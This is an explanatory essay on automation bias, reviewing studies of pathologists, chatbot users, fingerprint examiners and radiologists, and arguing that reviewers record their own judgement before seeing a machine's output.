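# Judging first and stating a reason: two habits against uncritical acceptance of machine output

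## Why reviewers accept wrong machine outputs

Many organisations now let a machine propose a decision and ask a person to approve it. For example, a pathologist checks a software estimate of how much of a tissue sample is tumour, or a programmer reads code that a language model wrote. The reviewer is meant to catch the machine's mistakes and is usually responsible for the result. Since the 1990s, psychologists have reported that reviewers let through errors they could have caught. They call this automation bias, which means following an automated output despite contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

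### A claims assessor and a machine

Take an assessor at an insurance company who approves or refuses claims. A program reads each file first and recommends one or the other; the assessor has the same file and makes the decision. The machine is right on 90% of claims. The assessor, working alone, would be right on 70%. (The numbers are invented.)

An assessor who is less accurate than the machine can still correct some of its errors, because the two do not make all the same mistakes. The machine gets one claim in ten wrong, and the assessor, judging alone, would have got some of those right. Automation bias leads the assessor to accept the machine's answer on some of these claims too.

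Reviewers accept wrong machine output in two ways, which researchers call errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice although the evidence against it is at hand. For example, a machine recommends paying a claim for a burst pipe, and the assessor approves it despite having read a plumber's invoice dated before the policy began. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a program that marks files that look fraudulent fails to mark a claim whose photographs appeared in a different claim last year. The assessor would have recognised the photographs, but does not look at them because the file is unmarked.

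Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. After a few weeks of mostly good recommendations, the assessor stops opening the attachments. The assessor skips this check whether or not the machine is right about a claim, but skipping it does harm only when the machine is wrong.

Anchoring is the tendency of a value or answer seen first to influence later judgements. It can affect even a reviewer who checks the machine's output. Suppose the machine proposes £4,000 for water damage that the assessor would have valued at £2,500 without seeing a figure. The assessor goes through the file line by line and still arrives at £3,300, which is too close to the machine's figure.

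Two further terms, overreliance and underreliance, describe how a decision turned out, whatever its cause. Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong. Parasuraman and Riley called this "misuse" in an early and influential paper on automation. Underreliance is rejecting an output that is right, as when the assessor pays a claim that the machine correctly recommended refusing, because the customer's letter was persuasive. Underreliance matters here because it makes general suspicion a poor remedy for automation bias. An assessor who ignored the machine would fall from 90% to 70%.

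### Why a good record weakens checking

Assessors accept wrong recommendations partly because the machine is usually right. Nine in ten proper checks only confirm the recommendation, so the assessor could have reached the same result faster by accepting it unchecked. Each check also takes minutes of reading while the queue grows. The penalty for a wrong acceptance comes late or not at all, because although a customer whose claim was wrongly refused may complain, one who was paid in error has no reason to.

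Reviewers don't have to be lazy to accept wrong outputs. When a reviewer and the machine disagree, the machine is usually right, so deferring to it seems sensible on any single claim. But by deferring, the reviewer loses the ability to notice the cases where the machine is wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI that over 100 experts helped to prepare. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they already thought well of AI.

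Attention matters too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the empirical studies and found that complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An assessor who has forty letters to answer while the phone rings is in this situation. The danger then comes at the first failure after a run of correct outputs. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) studied such failures in an experiment, comparing a first failure in which the automation gave wrong advice with one in which it gave none.

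### Instruction and expertise

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias", and early work on it studied aviation crews who relied on automated aids. Parasuraman and Manzey later reviewed the research and found the bias in novices and experts, in individuals and in teams. They concluded that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also found complacency in experts, and simple practice did not overcome it.

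A problem that cannot be "prevented" can still be reduced, and some of the newer experiments find conditions that reduce it. But the conclusion casts doubt on resolving to be careful as a fix, because a resolution is an instruction to oneself. To do better, a personal habit presumably has to change what the reviewer does at the moment of decision, and knowing about the bias will not be enough.

### The pathologists

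The problem persists with modern AI, even among specialists doing their own routine work. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years in the field, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then two weeks later assessed the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from an actual AI model, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

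With the AI's help, the experts' mean distance from the true value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To look for automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum share that a common form of DNA test needs. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, an expert moved across the threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected a wrong estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in the other 38.

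Those 38 cases give the study's headline rate of automation bias, 7%, in line with the 6 to 11% that an earlier review found across several medical specialties. The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including the many where no such reversal could happen because the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

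The 38 cases may also overstate the AI's influence. Estimates of this kind vary a lot, and no group of experts estimated the images twice without the AI, so some of the reversals may be ordinary variation between sittings.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring by modelling each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's own earlier estimate and the AI's, and found weights of 0.55 and 0.44. A rational person would give good independent advice roughly half the weight, so the 0.44 alone is little evidence of a problem. It is more worrying that the AI's estimate still influenced experts, though less strongly, when it was further from the truth than their own. Under the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Wrong reversals were no more frequent under time pressure (19 in each condition), but their average error was 28 points, compared with 19 without it. With so few cases,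 that difference is suggestive at most.

Experience helped somewhat. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance on the AI fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. This fits the older finding that experts, too, accept wrong outputs. The drawback is that experts rely less on the AI even when it is right.

### "Cognitive surrender"

The pathologists had at least made their own estimates two weeks earlier. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the Wharton School, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied people who could ask a chatbot before doing any thinking themselves. They coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, without constructing one's own. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but continues to reason.

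The three experiments had 1,372 participants in total and used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right answer that takes some working out. Participants with access to the chatbot could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each time with a short, confident rationale.

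In the first experiment 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot, which they consulted on slightly over half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was right, they followed it 93% of the time. When it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. The effect on accuracy was large:

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, its answer right | 71.0% |
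| Chatbot available, its answer wrong | 31.5% |

The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a cleaner measure of harm than the 80%, and probably the better number to quote. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. The 80% would therefore count someone as having surrendered even if they had already fallen for the tempting answer before the chatbot confirmed it. The drop in accuracy accounts for this because the people working alone faced the same temptation. If anything, it understates the effect on those who asked the chatbot, since it includes puzzles on which people didn't open the chat.

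Payment and immediate feedback can make people less likely to accept a machine's wrong answers. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. The rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers rose from 20% to 42%. But even these participants got only 45.5% of puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, against 64.2% on a single puzzle they had to do without it. Few claims assessors find out this quickly whether a decision was correct.

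In both studies the AI made people more confident. The pathologists' average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. In the first chatbot experiment, confidence rose from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third, where participants rated each answer, they were no less confident on the puzzles where the chatbot misled them. A reviewer who checks only when something feels doubtful is therefore relying on a feeling that the machine's answer may already have changed.

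Reviewers can often decline to judge. An assessor, for example, can send a claim to a colleague or ask for more documents. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money by being accurate. The AI was designed to be wrong almost every time, and no one has tested whether the effect is as strong with an AI that is usually right.

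The chatbot experiments have a similar gap, because a machine that is wrong on half the puzzles differs greatly from one that is wrong on a tenth of the claims. It is unclear whether accepting wrong outputs would be a bigger or smaller problem with the more accurate machine. Research on complacency suggests that people check a better machine less, so a larger share of its errors would go unnoticed. But it would also make fewer errors, and more of the deference to it would be justified.

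### What remains uncertain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats automation bias as real and persistent with new AI tools, but is cautious about nearly everything else. The bias appears to vary in size and persistence with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for their decisions. Outside researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems at work, and few studies have followed users over long periods, so it is hard to tell a passing adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. In one clinical study the report cites, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI support. If that happened to the claims assessor, the 70% would start to fall, and so would the chance of catching the machine's errors.

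Bengio and colleagues report research in which making people think slowly and deliberately counteracted mental shortcuts such as anchoring on the first suggestion. They also note that people hand work to AI because it is convenient, so a remedy that makes them do the work anyway removes some of the benefit.

Two habits would let reviewers add some of that deliberate thought with modest effort. The first is to record a rough answer before looking at the machine's. The second is to give a reason whenever they accept an output. Reviewers can do both whether or not the software requires it.

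## Recording an answer before looking

A prior judgement is an answer that a reviewer records before seeing the machine's output. The claims assessor reads the file, types "refuse: damage older than the policy", and only then opens the recommendation. This counts as a prior judgement because it meets three conditions:

- The assessor decided before any exposure to the output.
- The answer is specific enough for some outputs to contradict it.
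- The assessor recorded it, so it cannot drift afterwards.

The answer can be rough, and it will often be wrong, even if the assessor is right on 70% of claims. The absence of a flag is also output, so to catch the recycled photographs, the assessor would have to note whether the file looks fraudulent before finding out whether the program flagged it.

### Four borderline cases

An assessor who reads a file and feels that something is off has only a hunch, because no recommendation would contradict it. The assessor can take a recommendation to refuse as confirmation and, if the machine recommends payment, decide that the feeling was about something irrelevant, such as the customer's handwriting. A figure can also be too broad to contradict. "Between £2,000 and £3,000" is a prior judgement about the water damage, because the machine's £4,000 falls outside the range, but "under £10,000" would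 hardly ever conflict with the machine's estimate.

Suppose the file opens with a red banner recommending refusal, and the assessor looks away, reads the documents and types an answer. That answer is not a prior judgement, however honest the effort, because people are bad at setting aside something they have already seen. A reviewer whose software shows the recommendation first has to avoid seeing it before answering, even if that means covering part of the screen.

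A list of what a good answer must contain is harder to classify. Before reading a machine-drafted refusal letter, the assessor might note that it must cite the exclusion for gradual damage and give the deadline for an appeal. A letter without the deadline would contradict the list, so the list is a prior judgement, but only about those two points. It won't reveal that the letter has the wrong date for the leak. A list that reads "clear, polite and accurate" fails altogether, since almost any fluent letter will seem to satisfy it.

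A reviewer might also wait before looking at the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested both a delay and a first answer as cognitive forcing functions, which are steps imposed at the moment of decision to make a person think. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one. Some chose unaided, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. Others waited 30 seconds, while a message told them the AI was processing the image, and then saw the suggestion. Those who waited may have worked out an answer, but only the people who chose first had to commit to one before seeing the AI's.

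### The argument for the habit

The case for recording an answer first has four premises:

1. Seeing the output first changes what the reviewer notices and what seems plausible.
2. An answer recorded beforehand is free of that influence.
3. Disagreement between the recorded answer and the output therefore marks the cases worth checking.
4. The reviewer checks those cases well.

If all four hold, the reviewer catches errors that would otherwise have gone through. The fourth depends on how people respond when a machine disagrees with them, which separate experiments have studied. The other three each face a serious objection.

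### How knowing the answer changes the evidence

Anchoring is one reason to accept the first premise. The premise also includes the claim that the output changes which facts in the file look important. The classic evidence for this claim comes from research on hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that one would have expected it.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975), students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the description. Others also read that one of four possible outcomes had occurred, which was false for most of them. All the students then used the description to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

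Reporting an outcome made it seem more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57%, compared with 34% among students who didn't know the result. The less likely an outcome had seemed, the more a report of it raised the odds people gave it. If machine outputs have the same effect, they sway reviewers most when they are implausible, which is when reviewers most need to doubt them.

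The students also judged the evidence differently depending on which outcome they believed. One line of the description said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 for those who had read no outcome. An assessor who opens the recommendation first may read the file in the same way, noticing the date on the plumber's invoice if the recommendation is "refuse" or the customer's twenty years without a claim if it is "pay".

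One objection is that this shift may be reasonable. News of a British victory is evidence about how such wars go, and a reader may be right to learn from it. Fischhoff granted that learning could conceivably explain the shift. The objection is stronger when a machine is right on 90% of claims, because its recommendation is then good evidence, and an assessor who finds refusal more plausible after seeing "refuse" is reasoning well.

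Fischhoff's second experiment largely answers this. He gave 80 other students the descriptions with an outcome attached and told them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who really didn't know, barely less than the earlier 10.8. Learning doesn't explain this well, because the students were asked what they would have thought without the information. Either they didn't notice its influence or they couldn't undo it.

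Reviewers who see the machine's output first can't tell afterwards how much of their opinion came from it, and this is a bigger problem than the output changing their minds. A reviewer who sees the recommendation "refuse", then reads the file and finds that it supports refusal, will feel that two sources agree. But if the recommendation shaped how they read the file, they are counting it twice.

Hindsight bias appears in hundreds of papers, but the replication record for Fischhoff's paper is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate effect. The failures date from 2024 and 2025. It seems reasonable to believe in the effect but to be less sure of its size.

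People also take an outcome as fact, whereas they know a recommendation may be wrong. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* comes closer to the reviewer's situation. Participants compared a criminal's face with possible matches, each with a similarity score that supposedly came from facial recognition software. The scores were random, but participants judged a face as looking more like the criminal's when its score was higher. None of the candidates was the criminal, but 74% of participants identified one of them. The experiment shows that what people believe is a machine's output can influence a judgement that is supposed to be about the faces. It doesn't prove that the faces looked different to participants, because some may have treated the score as evidence and adjusted their ratings on purpose.

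### What a record protects

An output cannot influence an answer that the reviewer wrote down before seeing it. Writing the answer down matters because memory is unreliable. Fischhoff describes a study of predictions about President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Just before the trips, people estimated how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months afterward, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. An assessor who only thinks "probably refuse" could easily remember it as "could go either way" once the machine has recommended payment.

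Forensic scientists have faced the same problem and developed a procedure for it. A fingerprint examiner compares a print from a crime scene, often smudged or partial, with a clean print from a suspect. The examiner has to look at the suspect's print at some point, but doing so can influence what they see in the smudges. If the examiner uses the suspect's print to decide what the crime-scene print shows, and then counts the resemblance as evidence against the suspect, the reasoning is circular.

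The best-known example followed the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, when FBI examiners wrongly matched a print from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*, recount that the first examiner marked seven points on the crime-scene print, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's. They also cite an older account of British examiners who had to find 16 matching points. Once these examiners had reached an "inner conviction", they used the suspect's print to "tease the points out" of the crime-scene print. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working in a fixed order after the Mayfield case, partly because an official investigation had criticised its circular reasoning.

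An earlier procedure, sequential unmasking, required examiners to document the crime-scene evidence before seeing the suspect's sample. They could then change their notes as much as they liked, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too loose, because documenting a biased change makes the bias visible without preventing it. They proposed a stricter version called linear sequential unmasking. For a fingerprint, it would go like this:

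1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and marks its features.
2. The examiner records how confident they are in these markings.
3. If many of the markings are uncertain, several examiners may assess the print independently and agree on a reading before anyone sees the suspect's print.
4. The examiner sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
5. The examiner may revise the original markings, but only within limits, and documents every change.

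Dror and colleagues suggested that a laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete any. It could also tie the limit to confidence, so that examiners can revise tentative markings fairly freely, but changes to confident ones are forbidden or need a blind review by a colleague. The researchers did not want to ban all changes, because the suspect's print can draw an examiner's attention to something they missed.

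Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the idea to expert decisions in general, since the order in which people receive information can change what they decide. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the rule for choosing the order, which is to begin with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For a claim, the assessor would presumably look at the photographs and invoices first, then the customer's persuasive letter, and the machine's recommendation last. The assessor could also borrow the confidence rating and type "refuse, fairly sure", as a reminder to be more careful about abandoning that answer than one marked "guess".

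The objection to the second premise is that recording the first answer protects it but does little for the final one, which the reviewer gives after seeing the output. Ulery and colleagues tested 170 working fingerprint examiners with software that required them to mark features on the crime-scene print before it displayed the other one. Every examiner revised some markings, and in 90.3% of declared matches the examiner had added or deleted features after seeing the second print.

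Most of these changes were probably harmless, and some helped. Examiners spend more time on a print when they find a possible match, so they would find more features in it anyway. *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints* reports that examiners were much more likely to change unclear features than clear ones, as one would hope. First impressions could also be too pessimistic. Examiners sometimes judged a print good enough only to rule a suspect out, and when they compared it with a print from the same finger, they made the identification 26% of the time, which a rule against changing the first judgement would have prevented.

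But the study also contained one false match, in which the examiner had added almost all of the matching features after seeing the second print. Recording first did not prevent this error, but it left evidence, because anyone who compared the two sets of markings could have seen that the case for a match rested on late additions. An assessor working alone would have to make that comparison themselves, and be willing to ask why a confident "refuse" turned into "pay".

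Forensic experts don't all accept the fixed order. Ulery and colleagues note that some prefer to let examiners move back and forth between the stages. Dror and colleagues proposed their version in a letter to a journal and reported no trial of whether it makes identifications more accurate, so the forensic work is better evidence that the problem exists than that a fixed order solves it.

Recording an answer first also can't protect against what the reviewer already expects. Dror and colleagues list expectations built up through experience as a separate source of bias. An assessor who knows that the machine nearly always refuses claims for gradual damage can probably guess the recommendation on such a claim before opening it.

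### What a disagreement reveals

Some laboratories already hide the first examiner's answer from the second to find cases that need discussion. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes the firearms section of a laboratory in Houston, where a second examiner normally sees the first examiner's notes and conclusions while checking the work. In a blind verification, the laboratory hides these, and the second examiner works through the evidence from the start. A manager reviews both sets of conclusions, and the two examiners then discuss whether they agree. The claims assessor's role resembles the second examiner's, and the machine's resembles the first's.

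How much a comparison like this reveals depends on how often the two sides go wrong together. Take the invented figures again, with the machine right on 90% of claims and the assessor on 70%. Suppose that there are only two possible answers, pay and refuse. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the assessor is no more likely to be wrong on a claim that the machine gets wrong than on any other. Both are then right on 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of claims, and the other cells follow in the same way. Out of 100 claims:

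| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessor right** | 63 | 7 |
| **Assessor wrong** | 27 | 3 |

The two disagree on 34 claims, and these include seven of the machine's ten errors. A random sample of 34 claims would contain only three or four of those errors. On the 66 claims where both give the same answer, that answer is wrong three times, or 4.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the machine overall.

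However, the machine is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements, or 79%. A disagreement is therefore a reason to look again, but not enough reason to overrule the machine. An assessor who accepts the machine's answer whenever the two agree must settle more than 27 of the 34 disputed claims correctly to do better than the machine alone.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a procedure built on this principle. A person and a machine decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. If the second person is also right 70% of the time, independently of the others, then out of 100 claims the first person and the machine would both be right on 63 and disagree on 34. The second person would settle about 24 of those 34 correctly, for a total of about 87 correct answers. That is much better than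 one person alone and slightly worse than the machine alone.

Berger and colleagues found something similar with real decisions. They took six existing sets of human and machine judgements, on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest, and calculated what the procedure would have produced. In every set, it was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, but less accurate than the machine alone. It needed 28 to 44% fewer human decisions than the vote. The value of finding disputed cases depends on how good the follow-up check is. An assessor returning to a disputed claim might do better than a tiebreaker starting afresh, because the assessor can spend longer on it and knows which point is in dispute.

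Many tasks have more than two possible answers. If the assessor and the machine are each estimating the cost of water damage, they can both be wrong without agreeing, so a disagreement can expose errors that would go unnoticed in the table's two-answer case. But two estimates will almost never match exactly, so the assessor has to decide beforehand how large a gap counts as a disagreement. If they wait until they have seen the machine's £4,000, they will be tempted to call their own £2,500 close enough.

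### When both make the same mistakes

The strongest objection to the third premise is that it overstates how independent the two judgments are. The assessor and the machine read the same file, and a well-forged invoice may fool both. A machine trained on assessors' past decisions may also repeat their habitual mistakes. In all six of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people and machines agreed more often than their accuracy alone would explain. In every dataset except the one on predicting rearrest, though, people's decisions correlated more closely with other people's than with the machine's, which suggests that a machine can be a more useful second opinion than a colleague.

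Disagreement quickly becomes less informative as the assessor and the machine make more of the same errors. The next table keeps the assessor at 70% and the machine at 90%, and varies only how many claims in 100 both get wrong.

| Both wrong | Only assessor right | Only machine right | Share of machine's errors exposed | Machine right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (independent errors) | 7 | 27 | 70% | 79% |
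| 5 | 5 | 25 | 50% | 83% |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25% | 90% |
| 9 | 1 | 21 | 10% | 95% |

When the assessor and the machine are both wrong on the same 7.5 claims in 100, disagreement doesn't help the assessor choose which claims to check. The machine is right on 90% of the disputed claims, the same as its rate across all claims, so choosing at random would work just as well. When they are both wrong on the same nine claims in 100, the machine is wrong on about 5% of the claims where they disagree and about 12% of those where they agree, so the assessor would do better to check the agreements.

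The assessor's overall accuracy is 70% in every row, but their accuracy on the claims the machine gets wrong varies. That accuracy always equals the share of the machine's errors that disagreement exposes. Few reviewers know this figure for their own work. They could estimate it from their recorded answers on claims where the truth later came out, but with a machine that errs on one claim in ten, collecting enough cases would take a long time.

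Looking at the output first can lead an assessor to share the machine's errors. An assessor who always adopted its answer would share all ten of them. Recording an answer first prevents the shared errors that come from looking, but not those that come from reading the same misleading file. Berger and colleagues cite an argument that people and machines combine best when each has useful information that the other lacks. For example, an assessor who remembers that a pipe burst in the same house three years ago, before the company kept digital files, can catch an error that the machine could not have avoided.

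## Experiments on judging before seeing the machine's answer

Researchers can test whether recording an answer first changes people's behaviour by giving two groups the same task and the same machine advice. One group sees the advice at once, while the other answers first, then sees the advice and may revise. If the task has a definite answer, the researchers can score both groups.

For the claims assessor, three scores would matter: accuracy on claims the machine gets wrong, accuracy on claims it gets right, and overall accuracy. The habit could easily raise the first score but lower the second, by replacing overreliance on the machine with underreliance.

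Few studies directly compare judging before seeing the advice with judging after. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Participants answered before seeing the advice in 20 of these studies and saw it straight away in four, so only about two can have used both orders. Researchers probably ask for an answer first so they can tell whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Much of the overreliance in this literature therefore comes from people who had already judged for themselves.

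### Predicting crime and bad loans

Some of the earliest comparisons used predictions about defendants and borrowers. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. For one of the two tasks, they built a statistical model from the records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released before trial. About 30% of these defendants had missed court or been arrested again. The model estimated the risk of either outcome from five facts, such as age and number of earlier arrests. Participants estimated the same risk with the model's help, which Green and Chen presented in several ways. In one version, participants made their own prediction before seeing the model's.

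Later researchers describe the effect of judging first slightly differently. Buçinca and colleagues write that people made better decisions that way, while Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, call the gain in accuracy marginal. A gain of any size in overall accuracy can't show whether people resisted bad predictions or made better use of good ones. Moreover, the model's output was a probability, so for a single defendant there was often no plainly wrong advice to resist.

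Green and Chen also found that, however they presented the model, participants could not judge the accuracy of its predictions or their own, and did not rely on the model more when it performed better. This result is less encouraging for the habit, because a disagreement with the machine is of little use to someone who can't tell which side is more likely to be right.

Riccardo Fogliato, who led the 2022 study, had earlier tested the order of judgement on a similar task, predicting whether offenders would be rearrested (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021, *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*). *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses some of the data, describes the set-up. The 531 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, each judged 40 offender profiles. They learned the true outcome for the first 14 and received a risk tool's prediction for the other 26.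 Some saw the prediction with the profile, while others predicted first and could then revise. The tool was right on 67% of the cases in the reanalysis.

The experiment found no sign of anchoring and no difference in performance between the two orders. A later paper, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), questions whether the two groups were so similar. It calculates the scores that an ideally rational participant could have reached and finds that these differed between the groups. In an invented example, both groups score 62, but perfect use of the available information would have earned the first group 70 and the second only 65. The second group has then used its information better, even though the raw scores match.

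### Swapping ingredients

The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues did separate right advice from wrong. Its 199 participants, from Mechanical Turk, tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal. Each worked through two blocks of 12 scored meals, usually with a different form of AI help in each block. For every meal, they chose which ingredient to remove and then what to replace it with, each time from a separate list of about ten.

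The researchers simulated the AI, scripting it to pick the right ingredient to remove on 75% of meals. On the rest, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested removing the one with the second most, which in these meals was a low-carbohydrate food. A person could catch this error by comparing the picture with the AI's list of ingredients, which would omit, for example, bread that was visible on the plate.

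Some participants had ordinary explanations: they saw the suggestion at once, with figures for carbohydrates and similarity of flavour. In one version, the AI also gave a confidence level when it was unsure. Others had one of three cognitive forcing functions, which were choosing first, the 30-second wait, or having to click a button to see the suggestion. Another group had no AI. The results below are for choosing which ingredient to remove.

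| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions more than tripled the success rate on the meals where the AI was wrong. But people with no AI did far better on those same meals, so the forcing functions only partly offset the harm from the AI's wrong answers. Over all meals, people given forcing functions did not perform significantly differently from people given ordinary explanations, and both groups scored well below the 75% that the AI would have scored alone.

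The 27% is an average over all three forcing functions, so the experiment provides no separate estimate for judging first, although people often cite it in favour of that habit. The three designs did not differ significantly, but by a rough count fewer than fifty people tried each one, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference. If waiting 30 seconds works as well as answering first, the benefit may come from the pause and not from the recorded answer.

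People who judge first may still abandon correct answers when they see a wrong suggestion from the AI. Participants who chose first had no AI help at that point, like the group with no AI, so about 49% of their first answers on these meals should have been right. If their final accuracy was near the 27% average for the forcing functions, they must have abandoned almost half of those correct answers after seeing the AI's suggestion.

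A stricter measure counted an answer as correct only if the participant also chose the best replacement. For meals where the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants answered correctly 18% of the time with no AI, 3% with ordinary explanations and 9% with forcing functions. Forcing functions led to more correct answers than ordinary explanations, but did not significantly reduce the number of people who followed the AI's wrong suggestion (26%, against 30%).

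### How the forcing functions felt, and whom they helped

Participants rated the forcing functions as more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the forcing functions slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Working without the AI was the condition they disliked most and found most difficult, although people in that condition did best on the meals where the AI would have been wrong.

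Participants who trusted and liked the system more tended to perform worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues read this as a trade-off between designs that people accept and designs that protect them from the AI's errors. That may be right, but it could also be that people who trust the AI follow it more often, and so do worse when it errs, whatever the design. Either way, reviewers should be wary of choosing a way of working because it feels comfortable.

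The researchers also used a four-question test to measure "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and divided participants at the median. On the strict measure, forcing functions raised accuracy on the AI's errors from 2% to 11% in the high group. In the low group, accuracy rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The researchers concluded that forcing functions mostly help people who already like to think hard.

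The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. On the simpler measure, choosing the right ingredient to remove, the high group improved from 8% to 29% and the low group from 9% to 26%. Both gains were significant and nearly the same size. A significant result in one group but not in another doesn't by itself show that the groups differ.

People who enjoy thinking weren't more sceptical of the AI. With ordinary explanations, the high group followed its wrong suggestions on 77% of meals, compared with 50% for the low group, who made more mistakes of their own instead. The high group also disliked the forcing functions, perhaps because even people who enjoy careful thought can find it tiresome when software requires it. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their liking from 3.75 to 3.44, while the low group's ratings did not change significantly.

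### Radiologists reading X-rays

Professionals might respond differently from online workers, since they have their own routines and more reason to trust their judgement. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a company that provides healthcare for pets. Each radiologist read X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The AI output listed a confidence level for every finding and flagged those at 60% or higher with a red triangle. Eleven of the radiologists saw this output together with the image. The other eight completed their diagnoses first, then revealed the output and could revise them.

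The researchers treated a finding as present if at least half of a separate panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had seen it. By this standard the AI was right 94% of the time, but only 7% of the findings were present, so an AI that never flagged anything would have been right 93% of the time. The researchers also chose images on which the panel often disagreed, which makes some of the "errors" in the study debatable.

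The radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for those who saw its answers at once. Most findings were obviously absent, so the ones the AI flagged are more informative. The radiologists who judged first marked 65% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 71% for the others.

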